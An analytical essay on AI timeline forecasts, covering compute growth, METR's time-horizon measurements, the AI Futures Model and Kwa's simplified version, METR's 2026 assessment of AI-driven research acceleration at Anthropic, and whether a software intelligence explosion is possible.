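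Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, argues that current growth can last until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might not last. Raw compute may understate what the new chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. This could matter for RL, which involves running a model many times.

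### Time horizons sped up anyway

Growth in OpenAI's compute seems to have held steady through 2025, and growth in world chip sales has fallen since 2023. Under the rule, time horizons should therefore have grown at their old rate or more slowly, but they have grown faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) still gives a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, for the whole period since 2019. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

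Part of the change comes from METR enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228. With the old suite and testing software, the post-2023 doubling time was 165 days. The update raised the measured time horizon of the same GPT-5 model from 138 minutes to 214. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which could explain some of the acceleration. But progress stayed fast after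 that. By METR's new estimates, the time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling about every 3.7 months.

Errors in the human times don't seem to explain it either. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats those times, and no version changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's November update added far longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

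If the rule held with its original constants, going from 196 days to 131 would require compute growth to rise from fourfold a year to about eightfold, and going to 89 days would require about 21-fold. No measurement of compute shows such a rise, so something else must have changed.

The shift of compute into RL is one candidate. Whitfill and colleagues' equations allow for compute moving from experiments to training. They estimate that training uses about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, and doubling that share would give a one-time increase of only about 30% in the time horizon. For the shift to have a large effect, RL would have to be much more productive than the training it replaced. The other main candidate is AI speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR considers this the likely cause of most of a recent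 acceleration at Anthropic.

The faster trend may still depend on compute. If it does, and the rule applies from now on, slower compute growth would lengthen the doubling time as follows:

| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time, starting from 7 months | Doubling time, starting from 131 days (4.3 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 7 months | 4.3 months |
| 3× | 8.8 months | 5.4 months |
| 2.5× | 10.6 months | 6.5 months |
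| 2× | 14 months | 8.6 months |

In the right-hand column, time horizons double almost as fast as they did over 2019–2025 even if compute growth halves. On the faster trend, doubling every 131 days from Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% time horizon reaches a month of work (about 167 hours) around September 2027. That is before the 2028 slowdown in OpenAI's projections, so the four-year delay in the original forecast disappears. A slowdown in 2028 would still delay AGI if AGI requires much longer tasks or much higher reliability.

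## The AI Futures Model and a simpler version of it

The AI Futures Model is mostly about AI that does research, which Whitfill and colleagues left out. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, released the model in December 2025. It forecasts when AI will take over the work of improving AI, and how fast AI would improve afterwards. The group largely avoids the term AGI because people define it so differently, and instead gives dates for narrower milestones.

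### From coding to self-improvement

The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Running on 5% of the company's computing power, it could get as much coding done on its own as the programmers would without AI.

The December version estimates when this milestone will arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend. Each forecaster chooses the length of task that an AI would have to complete with 80% reliability to count as an AC. The model then calculates how much effective compute would produce that time horizon and when a company will have that much compute.

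AI research also takes judgement about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what the results mean, which the project calls "research taste". A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all the coding and, despite its name, only has to match the best human researcher's taste. The time between AC and SAR depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how quickly it improves, and how much faster coding speeds up research. Each further speedup in coding helps less, because the company has a limited number of chips to run experiments on.

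Once AI does all the research, better taste leads to better AI, which has better taste. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly taste improves compared with how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If nothing else changes, the model gives:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Here b is the time each doubling of research speed takes, relative to the doubling before it. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and m measures how fast taste improves as effective compute grows. The project's median values, 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, give a b of about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling took a year, the first four would take 5.4 years in total. The model behind *AI 2027* had a b of about 0.7. With the same one-year start, four doublings would take about 2.5 years and, in theory, infinitely many would take 3.3 years.

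The doublings get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations. The results range from ASI within months of SAR to a stall that ends only when the company gets more compute. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, the model gives a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI in under a year. Lifland's own estimate is 30%.

### Where compute enters

Larger training runs raise effective compute directly. Compute also limits how many experiments researchers can run and how many copies of an AI can work on research. The project expects growth in compute to slow as chip production, investment and energy reach their limits.

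The AI Futures Project reports that software improvements account for most of the progress toward AGI in most of its simulations. This counts only direct contributions, so it leaves out how much software progress itself depends on compute for experiments.

The switch from the *AI 2027* model better shows how much the compute assumptions matter. With median settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than AC, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributes about two of those five years to AI helping less with research before that point, and about one to revised settings. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added another year, as did counting experiment compute, which the old model ignored. Compute therefore accounts for at most two of the five years.

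Compute probably matters more between AC and ASI. When the doublings get longer, as they do in the median case, self-improvement slows without more chips. A brief check by the project suggested that growing compute is the main reason AI advances faster in the full model than b alone would imply.

### Kwa's eight-parameter version

The full model has 33 parameters. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, Thomas Kwa cut them to eight. Kwa found the original hard to understand and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. The simpler version doesn't use time horizons at all, and it treats coding and research taste as one skill. It has two equations:

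dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × [ln(C × S) − ln E_hac])

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's values |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| C | Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| f | Fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do | 25–50% in January 2026 |
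| α and ζ | How strongly labour (α) and compute (ζ) raise research output | Sum of 0.8–1, of which α is 12–35% |
| β | How quickly software improvements get harder to find | 0.3–1 |
| v | How quickly effective compute turns into automation | 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2 |
| E_hac | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |
| σ | The logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 | |

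The first equation adds a factor of 1/(1 − f) to the one that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms. If AI can do a quarter of the tasks (f = 0.25), people can spend all their time on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/0.75, or 1.33, times as much human work. At 50% automation the factor is 2, and at 99% it is 100. Kwa assumes that AI does its share so quickly that only the human tasks limit the speed of research.

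The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into f, the share of work that is automated. Multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v) raises f from 50% to 73%, and doing so again raises it to 88%. That multiple is about 4.5 at the fast end of Kwa's range and 67 at the slow end. Because f never reaches 100%, some work always remains for people.

With compute growing 2.6-fold a year and software fivefold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Compute's direct share of that growth is ln 2.6 / ln 13, or about 37%, which is lower than the 55% from Google DeepMind's figures.

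The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in the second half of 2032. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times today's research output. Kwa calls several of the assumptions deliberately conservative, including the assumption that AI never automates all of the research. But the inputs are mostly educated guesses, and the work took about 15 hours. Kwa also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

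### Which inputs move the date

β and v move Kwa's date the most. Even so, a β of 0.9, near the pessimistic end, only delays 99% automation to 2034. A slow v doesn't push it into 2036 until each step from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute. How research output depends on labour relative to compute hardly matters, because both grow quickly. That is fortunate, since the modellers disagree about it. Kwa gives compute most of the weight, while the appendix by Whitfill and colleagues gives labour twice as much as experiment compute.

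The sensitivity analysis is less informative about compute, because Kwa gives compute a single path and no range. Running the two equations with every other range at its midpoint fills part of this gap:

| Growth in compute from 2026 | 99% automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Kwa's path | Early 2033 |
| Half as fast, in log terms | About 2040 |
| None | After about two centuries |

Halving the growth of compute delays the result by about seven years, far more than a β of 0.9 does. The delay is this long, even though compute's direct share is only 37%, because software progress in the model also depends heavily on compute. By 2035, on Kwa's path with midpoint values, more compute has raised research output about 110-fold, automation has raised it about threefold and hiring less than twofold. Automation contributes little because α is only about 0.2. At 99% automation, people's work goes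 100 times as far, but this raises research output only about 2.5-fold (100 to the power of 0.2).

The seven-year delay depends on the form of the first equation, which nobody has tested with millions of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips. AIs might find ways to learn more from each experiment. Lifland similarly notes that the full model leaves out the possibility that a company with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs less compute.

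Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. One of Kwa's examples of a wall is compute and labour growth slowing around 2030 with no new breakthroughs. If the equations are right, much slower compute growth alone would be enough to create one.

### Do the doublings get easier?

Another assumption, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", can move the full model's date even further. It sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before. According to Kwa, changing it alone can move AC from 2028 to 2049.

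Suppose AC is ten doublings away, the next doubling takes five months, and effective compute grows steadily. If every doubling takes equally long, AC arrives in 50 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, AC arrives in 33 months, and if each takes 10% more, AC arrives in 80. The last two cases differ by nearly four years, but they would look almost the same in the first few months of data.

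The AI Futures Project expects the doublings of AI's time horizon to get easier, which it calls superexponential growth. It reasons that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which will make the time horizon infinite. A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate is always finite, so the growth has to speed up at some point.

This argument doesn't show when the speed-up would happen. The project accepts that the trend could stay exponential for years and then jump when researchers find a new method. An AC also needs only to replace today's programmers, and it isn't obvious that this requires a very long time horizon, let alone an infinite one.

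In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the model, replaced its superexponential growth with exponential growth. This delayed the forecast for AC by five years, to 2034. Using the faster four-month doubling time of recent models then made it earlier, at 2030. Kokotajlo attributed the recent speed to the shift of compute into RL and expected it to fade.

The recent acceleration is therefore weak evidence for superexponential growth, and part of it may come from the uneven scale that Fithian found. Gregory Lewis takes this objection further in *General capability* (2026), arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but doesn't show how much better. If so, "exponential" and "superexponential" describe the measure and not the AI, and more data on time horizons can't settle whether growth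 is superexponential. A forecaster can answer that the units don't matter if a particular time horizon reliably goes with the ability to replace programmers, but nobody knows which time horizon that is. In December Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years.

### Tasks too long to measure

Even a forecaster who trusts the scale will find it hard to tell how fast the time horizon is growing now. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. Later that month, the best models' time horizons had passed eight hours.

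Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at four months per doubling.

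Some demonstrations suggested that the measured time horizon was too low. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a browser or a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. But the projects were unusually well specified, and the results weren't perfect.

Kokotajlo worried in December that METR would more or less give up on the measurement by 2027, because longer tasks cost more to build and to pay people to do. METR instead published an enlarged suite on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that matches the top of the 15-to-40-hour range Cotra gave in January.

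In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Task length is only part of the problem. RL works best on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and METR's original suite consisted of such tasks. Choosing a research direction is harder to check, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

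METR therefore added tasks that depend more on judgement. Its staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, but Newsroom America reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, after rating models "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

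These results are more directly relevant to SAR than to AC, because SAR requires research taste. But they also give reason for caution about AC, since real programming involves more than passing tests. OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite.

### Measuring speed-ups and revenue instead

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying on time horizons alone and began also using AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", which is how much faster programmers work with AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that it's unclear what time horizon an AC would have, and that disagreement over superexponential growth leads to very different dates.

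Uplift is their favourite. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today, has the remainder doubling every five months, and expects an AC at an uplift of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. Estimates of today's uplift vary widely, but they change the answer less than one might expect:

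| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | Bottom of that range | May 2030 |

These dates span less than three years, while changing the time-horizon parameter moved AC by 21 years. The doubling time matters more. If the remainder doubled every ten months, Kokotajlo's estimate would move to early 2030.

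The evidence for the doubling time is poor. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would be a doubling every two months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. An earlier METR study also found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Lifland and colleagues reply that a constant bias wouldn't change the trend much, but this doesn't apply if the two surveys asked different kinds of people.

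Companies have better records of revenue, but it is less closely tied to coding ability. The AI Futures Project reports that revenue at the leading AI company has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It extends that trend to a guess at how much revenue would coincide with AC. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company devotes to customers.

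All three methods give similar dates for AC, and Kokotajlo treats this as a reason for more confidence. But the methods aren't fully independent, because the same people chose the settings for each, and they say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Each method also feeds into the same model of effective compute, so an error in the compute projection would affect all three dates.

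### How the forecasts moved

The published medians for AC have moved earlier twice:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

For the December figure, Lifland added more than a year to the model's result, mainly to account for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. The April update gives the starting point as early 2032. The project published another forecast in November 2026.

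Most of the change came in April. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's new suite and newly tested models pointed to faster growth. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut it to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an AC from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With steady growth at four months per doubling, that change alone brings AC forward by about six months.

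The medians had moved to later dates in 2025. Around the time of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo expected a superhuman coder in 2028 and Lifland in 2030. Both chose later dates with the new model, but by August they had returned to roughly where they started. The August ranges are still very wide. Lifland's runs from June 2027 to October 2070, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

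New expectations about compute did not contribute to these shifts. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, said in August that the AI Futures Project hadn't updated its projections of compute and staff since December, and that his own expectations for AI spending had risen since then.

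## METR's 2026 measurement of faster progress at Anthropic

The AI Futures Model's forecasts depend on how much AI already speeds up AI research, which forecasters had mostly guessed from staff surveys. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives a more direct estimate for one company. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. If METR is right, some of today's progress comes from AI rather than from adding chips or staff faster, and a forecast based only on the growth of compute will give dates that are too late.

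### A steeper rise on Anthropic's index

METR sent the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff to Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, ending on 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

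The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones. METR compared how fast scores rose in two periods:

acceleration = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It rounds this to "around twice" and would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

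The ratio depends heavily on where the analyst splits the data. Anthropic did a similar calculation in the spring, when it released Claude Mythos Preview. With the split at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the split one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The second ratio was higher because the period after the split was very short and contained one big jump. METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

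Including unreleased models also raises the estimate, and adding the latest of them raised an earlier estimate of 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, which would exaggerate the recent gain, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. These figures all come from well-specified tasks, the kind on which AI does best. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturated, which makes the newest models the hardest to score.

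Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to treating AI progress as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The measurement is too noisy to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

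### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Its staff reached the figure by considering what else could have made progress faster and combining that with interviews and internal records, rather than by using a formula.

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing fast enough to explain the change of pace. Training compute still grew, and that growth presumably still supplied a large part of the progress. A company can also speed up its research by giving researchers more compute for experiments, or by running more copies of its AI to help them.

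Hiring is another possible cause, and METR looked at staffing data. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate. She also doubts that hiring any number of people could have had this effect, since ten people do not get ten times as much done in an hour as one.

METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The 80% figure is about why progress is still fast a year later. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". So if AI is behind the speed-up, it contributes mostly by working alongside people.

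Outsiders can't properly check these findings. They can use public models to dispute the index, but they can't verify the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

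The missing estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful. With them, an outsider could have used the earlier logarithm formula to calculate compute's share of Anthropic's recent progress, instead of relying on industry-wide averages.

### Self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips

The 80% matters because AI that speeds up AI research could start a feedback loop. Better software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI, or a smarter one, which then do more research and improve the software further. If each improvement comes faster than the last, the result is the software intelligence explosion that the model by Whitfill and colleagues rules out.

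Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that in many models the outcome depends on a single number:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

If AI does all the research and r is 1.5, doubling the research effort yields 1.5 doublings of software efficiency. On the same chips, that allows 1.5 more doublings of research effort, which yield 2.25 doublings of efficiency, and so on. If r is 0.5, the same steps yield half a doubling and then a quarter, because good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. The loop accelerates if r is above 1 and dies out if r is below 1.

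An explosion would make timelines depend much less on compute. In the earlier example, where AI needed 1,000 times today's effective compute and algorithms improved threefold a year, freezing compute caused a delay of 3.4 years. If software instead doubled every month, much faster than anyone has measured, the thousandfold gain would take 8.6 months with compute growing 3.75-fold a year. With compute frozen, it would take ten months, a delay of about six weeks.

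Compute would still affect when the loop starts, because building the AI that does the research takes compute. It would also limit how many copies could run at first. So an explosion would reduce the dependence on compute much more for ASI than for AGI. If r is below 1, ASI depends on new chips too, as in the AI Futures Model's median case, where each doubling of research speed takes longer than the last.

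METR's result doesn't show that r is above 1. AI assistance can make research faster by a constant factor without causing an explosion. An explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing on roughly constant hardware, and Anthropic's hardware was not constant.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She argues that if progress is twice as fast, AI is helping researchers far more than twofold. Her calculation has three steps.

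If compute and algorithms each normally supply half of the growth in effective compute, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If algorithms normally supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this to two to three times, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

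Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in research, so the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for their loss. Sustaining a faster pace requires research labour to grow faster too, and since hiring hasn't sped up, AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra concludes that AI may now be multiplying research labour about tenfold, as if researchers lived through ten days for every day that passes outside, though she thinks substantially more or less is plausible.

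Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold uplift, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her figure. But other evidence suggests a smaller uplift. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the code is as good and as concise as before, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

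In a survey METR (2026) published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median increase in the value of the work was only 1.4- to twofold, so reported speed is a poor guide to how much more research gets done. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also objected that a survey of the company's staff had a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing.

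Running Cotra's steps backwards shows how much depends on this. The table assumes that compute and algorithms normally supply equal shares of progress, and it ignores the depletion of easy ideas:

| Increase in research labour | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.1× |
| 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× |

A twofold uplift would therefore account for only about a fifth of a doubling in the overall pace. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, either the uplift at Anthropic is far larger than METR's survey respondents reported, or the square-root rule is wrong.

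### The forecasts move to 2027

Cotra's headline extrapolation is that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. A simplified calculation shows how compounding could produce such a date. In the past year, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If each such batch of progress doubles the pace again, the next batch would take six months and the one after it three, and all further batches together would take no more than a year. Without compounding, the pace would stay at twice the old one, and five more batches would take five years.

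Cotra calls the extrapolation naive. METR's data can't confirm the condition, because they show one change of pace rather than a series.

The AI Futures Project published new forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is about 80% of the way from 1 to 1.9. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The speed-up surprised them, because in August even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of one that large by November.

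All of the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They used several methods:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
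| Recent growth in AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| AI's speed-up of software research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Each method relies on METR's estimate, on figures from Anthropic, or on both, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment was the biggest single influence on their views.

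The earliest date deserves the least weight. To get it, the project ran its existing model many times and discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. The model gave less than a 4% chance of such a match, so the estimate may be too high or the model may be wrong. Filtering ignores both possibilities because it assumes the real world is one of the model's rare cases. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted dates got later.

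They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses "superintelligence" for nearly the same thing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

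### Reasons for doubt

Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year. The result surprised people who had thought hard about the question, which is a reason both to revise forecasts and to look for other explanations.

The best rival explanation is reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that the best public scores on Epoch AI's index also began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. That speedup came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores showed no speedup in 2024, but even without internal data they show one of about the same size in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup,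 because they weren't good enough yet. So perhaps each company sped up once, when it began using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale, and Anthropic did so later.

This would also help explain why the ratio drops to 1.4 when METR includes all developers, since the comparison period then contains OpenAI's earlier acceleration. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR believes that AI has since become the main cause, but its reasons are redacted.

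After OpenAI's break, its scores rose roughly in a straight line. If Anthropic's acceleration has the same cause, its scores should keep rising at about the current rate in 2027. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, they should curve upwards. A year of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right when the uncertainty range for the slope is 1.5 to 2.8.

A shortage of compute for experiments could also stop the speed-up from compounding. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun, but stresses that AI assistance doesn't add chips and that all experiments share a limited supply. He writes that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

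The tightness of the limit depends on the weight of labour in research, which the modellers disagree about. The next table shows the labour needed to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast with no extra experiment compute. It also shows the r needed for an explosion on fixed chips, if better software multiplies AI labour but doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. Both columns are based on the assumption that doubling labour and experiment compute together doubles the pace of research.

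| Weight of labour | Labour needed | r needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds (the appendix by Whitfill and colleagues) | 4× | 1.5 |
| Half (Cotra) | 6× | 2 |
| One fifth (roughly Kwa's timelines model) | 98× | 5 |

With Kwa's weight, the twelvefold uplift reported by Anthropic's staff would make algorithms improve only 1.6 times as fast. So if METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, compute limits research much less than it does in Kwa's model. AI may be helping researchers choose better experiments or get more out of each one, as well as do the same work faster. A sceptic who accepts Kwa's model could instead conclude that AI causes less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

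METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This finding is directly relevant to the dispute, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

The arithmetic so far multiplies compute and algorithms as separate factors. That works only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but for some algorithms the proportion changes with the size of the run.

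In Davidson's made-up example, Mixture of Experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that starts at 10²⁰ FLOP without the method and ends at 10²⁵ FLOP with it increases its effective compute 400,000-fold. If the developer adopts the method before scaling up, the method seems to contribute a factor of 1.1, or less than 1% of the growth on a log scale. If the developer scales up first, the method contributes a factor of four, or about 11%. Both calculations are correct, but part of the gain requires both the method and the compute, so no formula can assign it to just one of them. Compute's shares in the earlier table, from 28% to 59%, have the same weakness.

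The main experimental evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published by Hans Gundlach and colleagues in November 2025. They ran the experiment described earlier, in which the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with training compute. They also tested individual innovations in small models. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, out of the roughly 22,000-fold gain that earlier researchers had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Unlike the Transformer's advantage, the benefit of many other innovations hardly changed with scale. This suggests that scale dependence comes mostly from rare architectural changes and not from steady, smaller improvements.

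Scale dependence counts against a software intelligence explosion, because estimates of r from years when compute was growing would be too high. Some of the efficiency gain in the numerator would have come from running good ideas on increasingly large machines. That part of the gain would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed.

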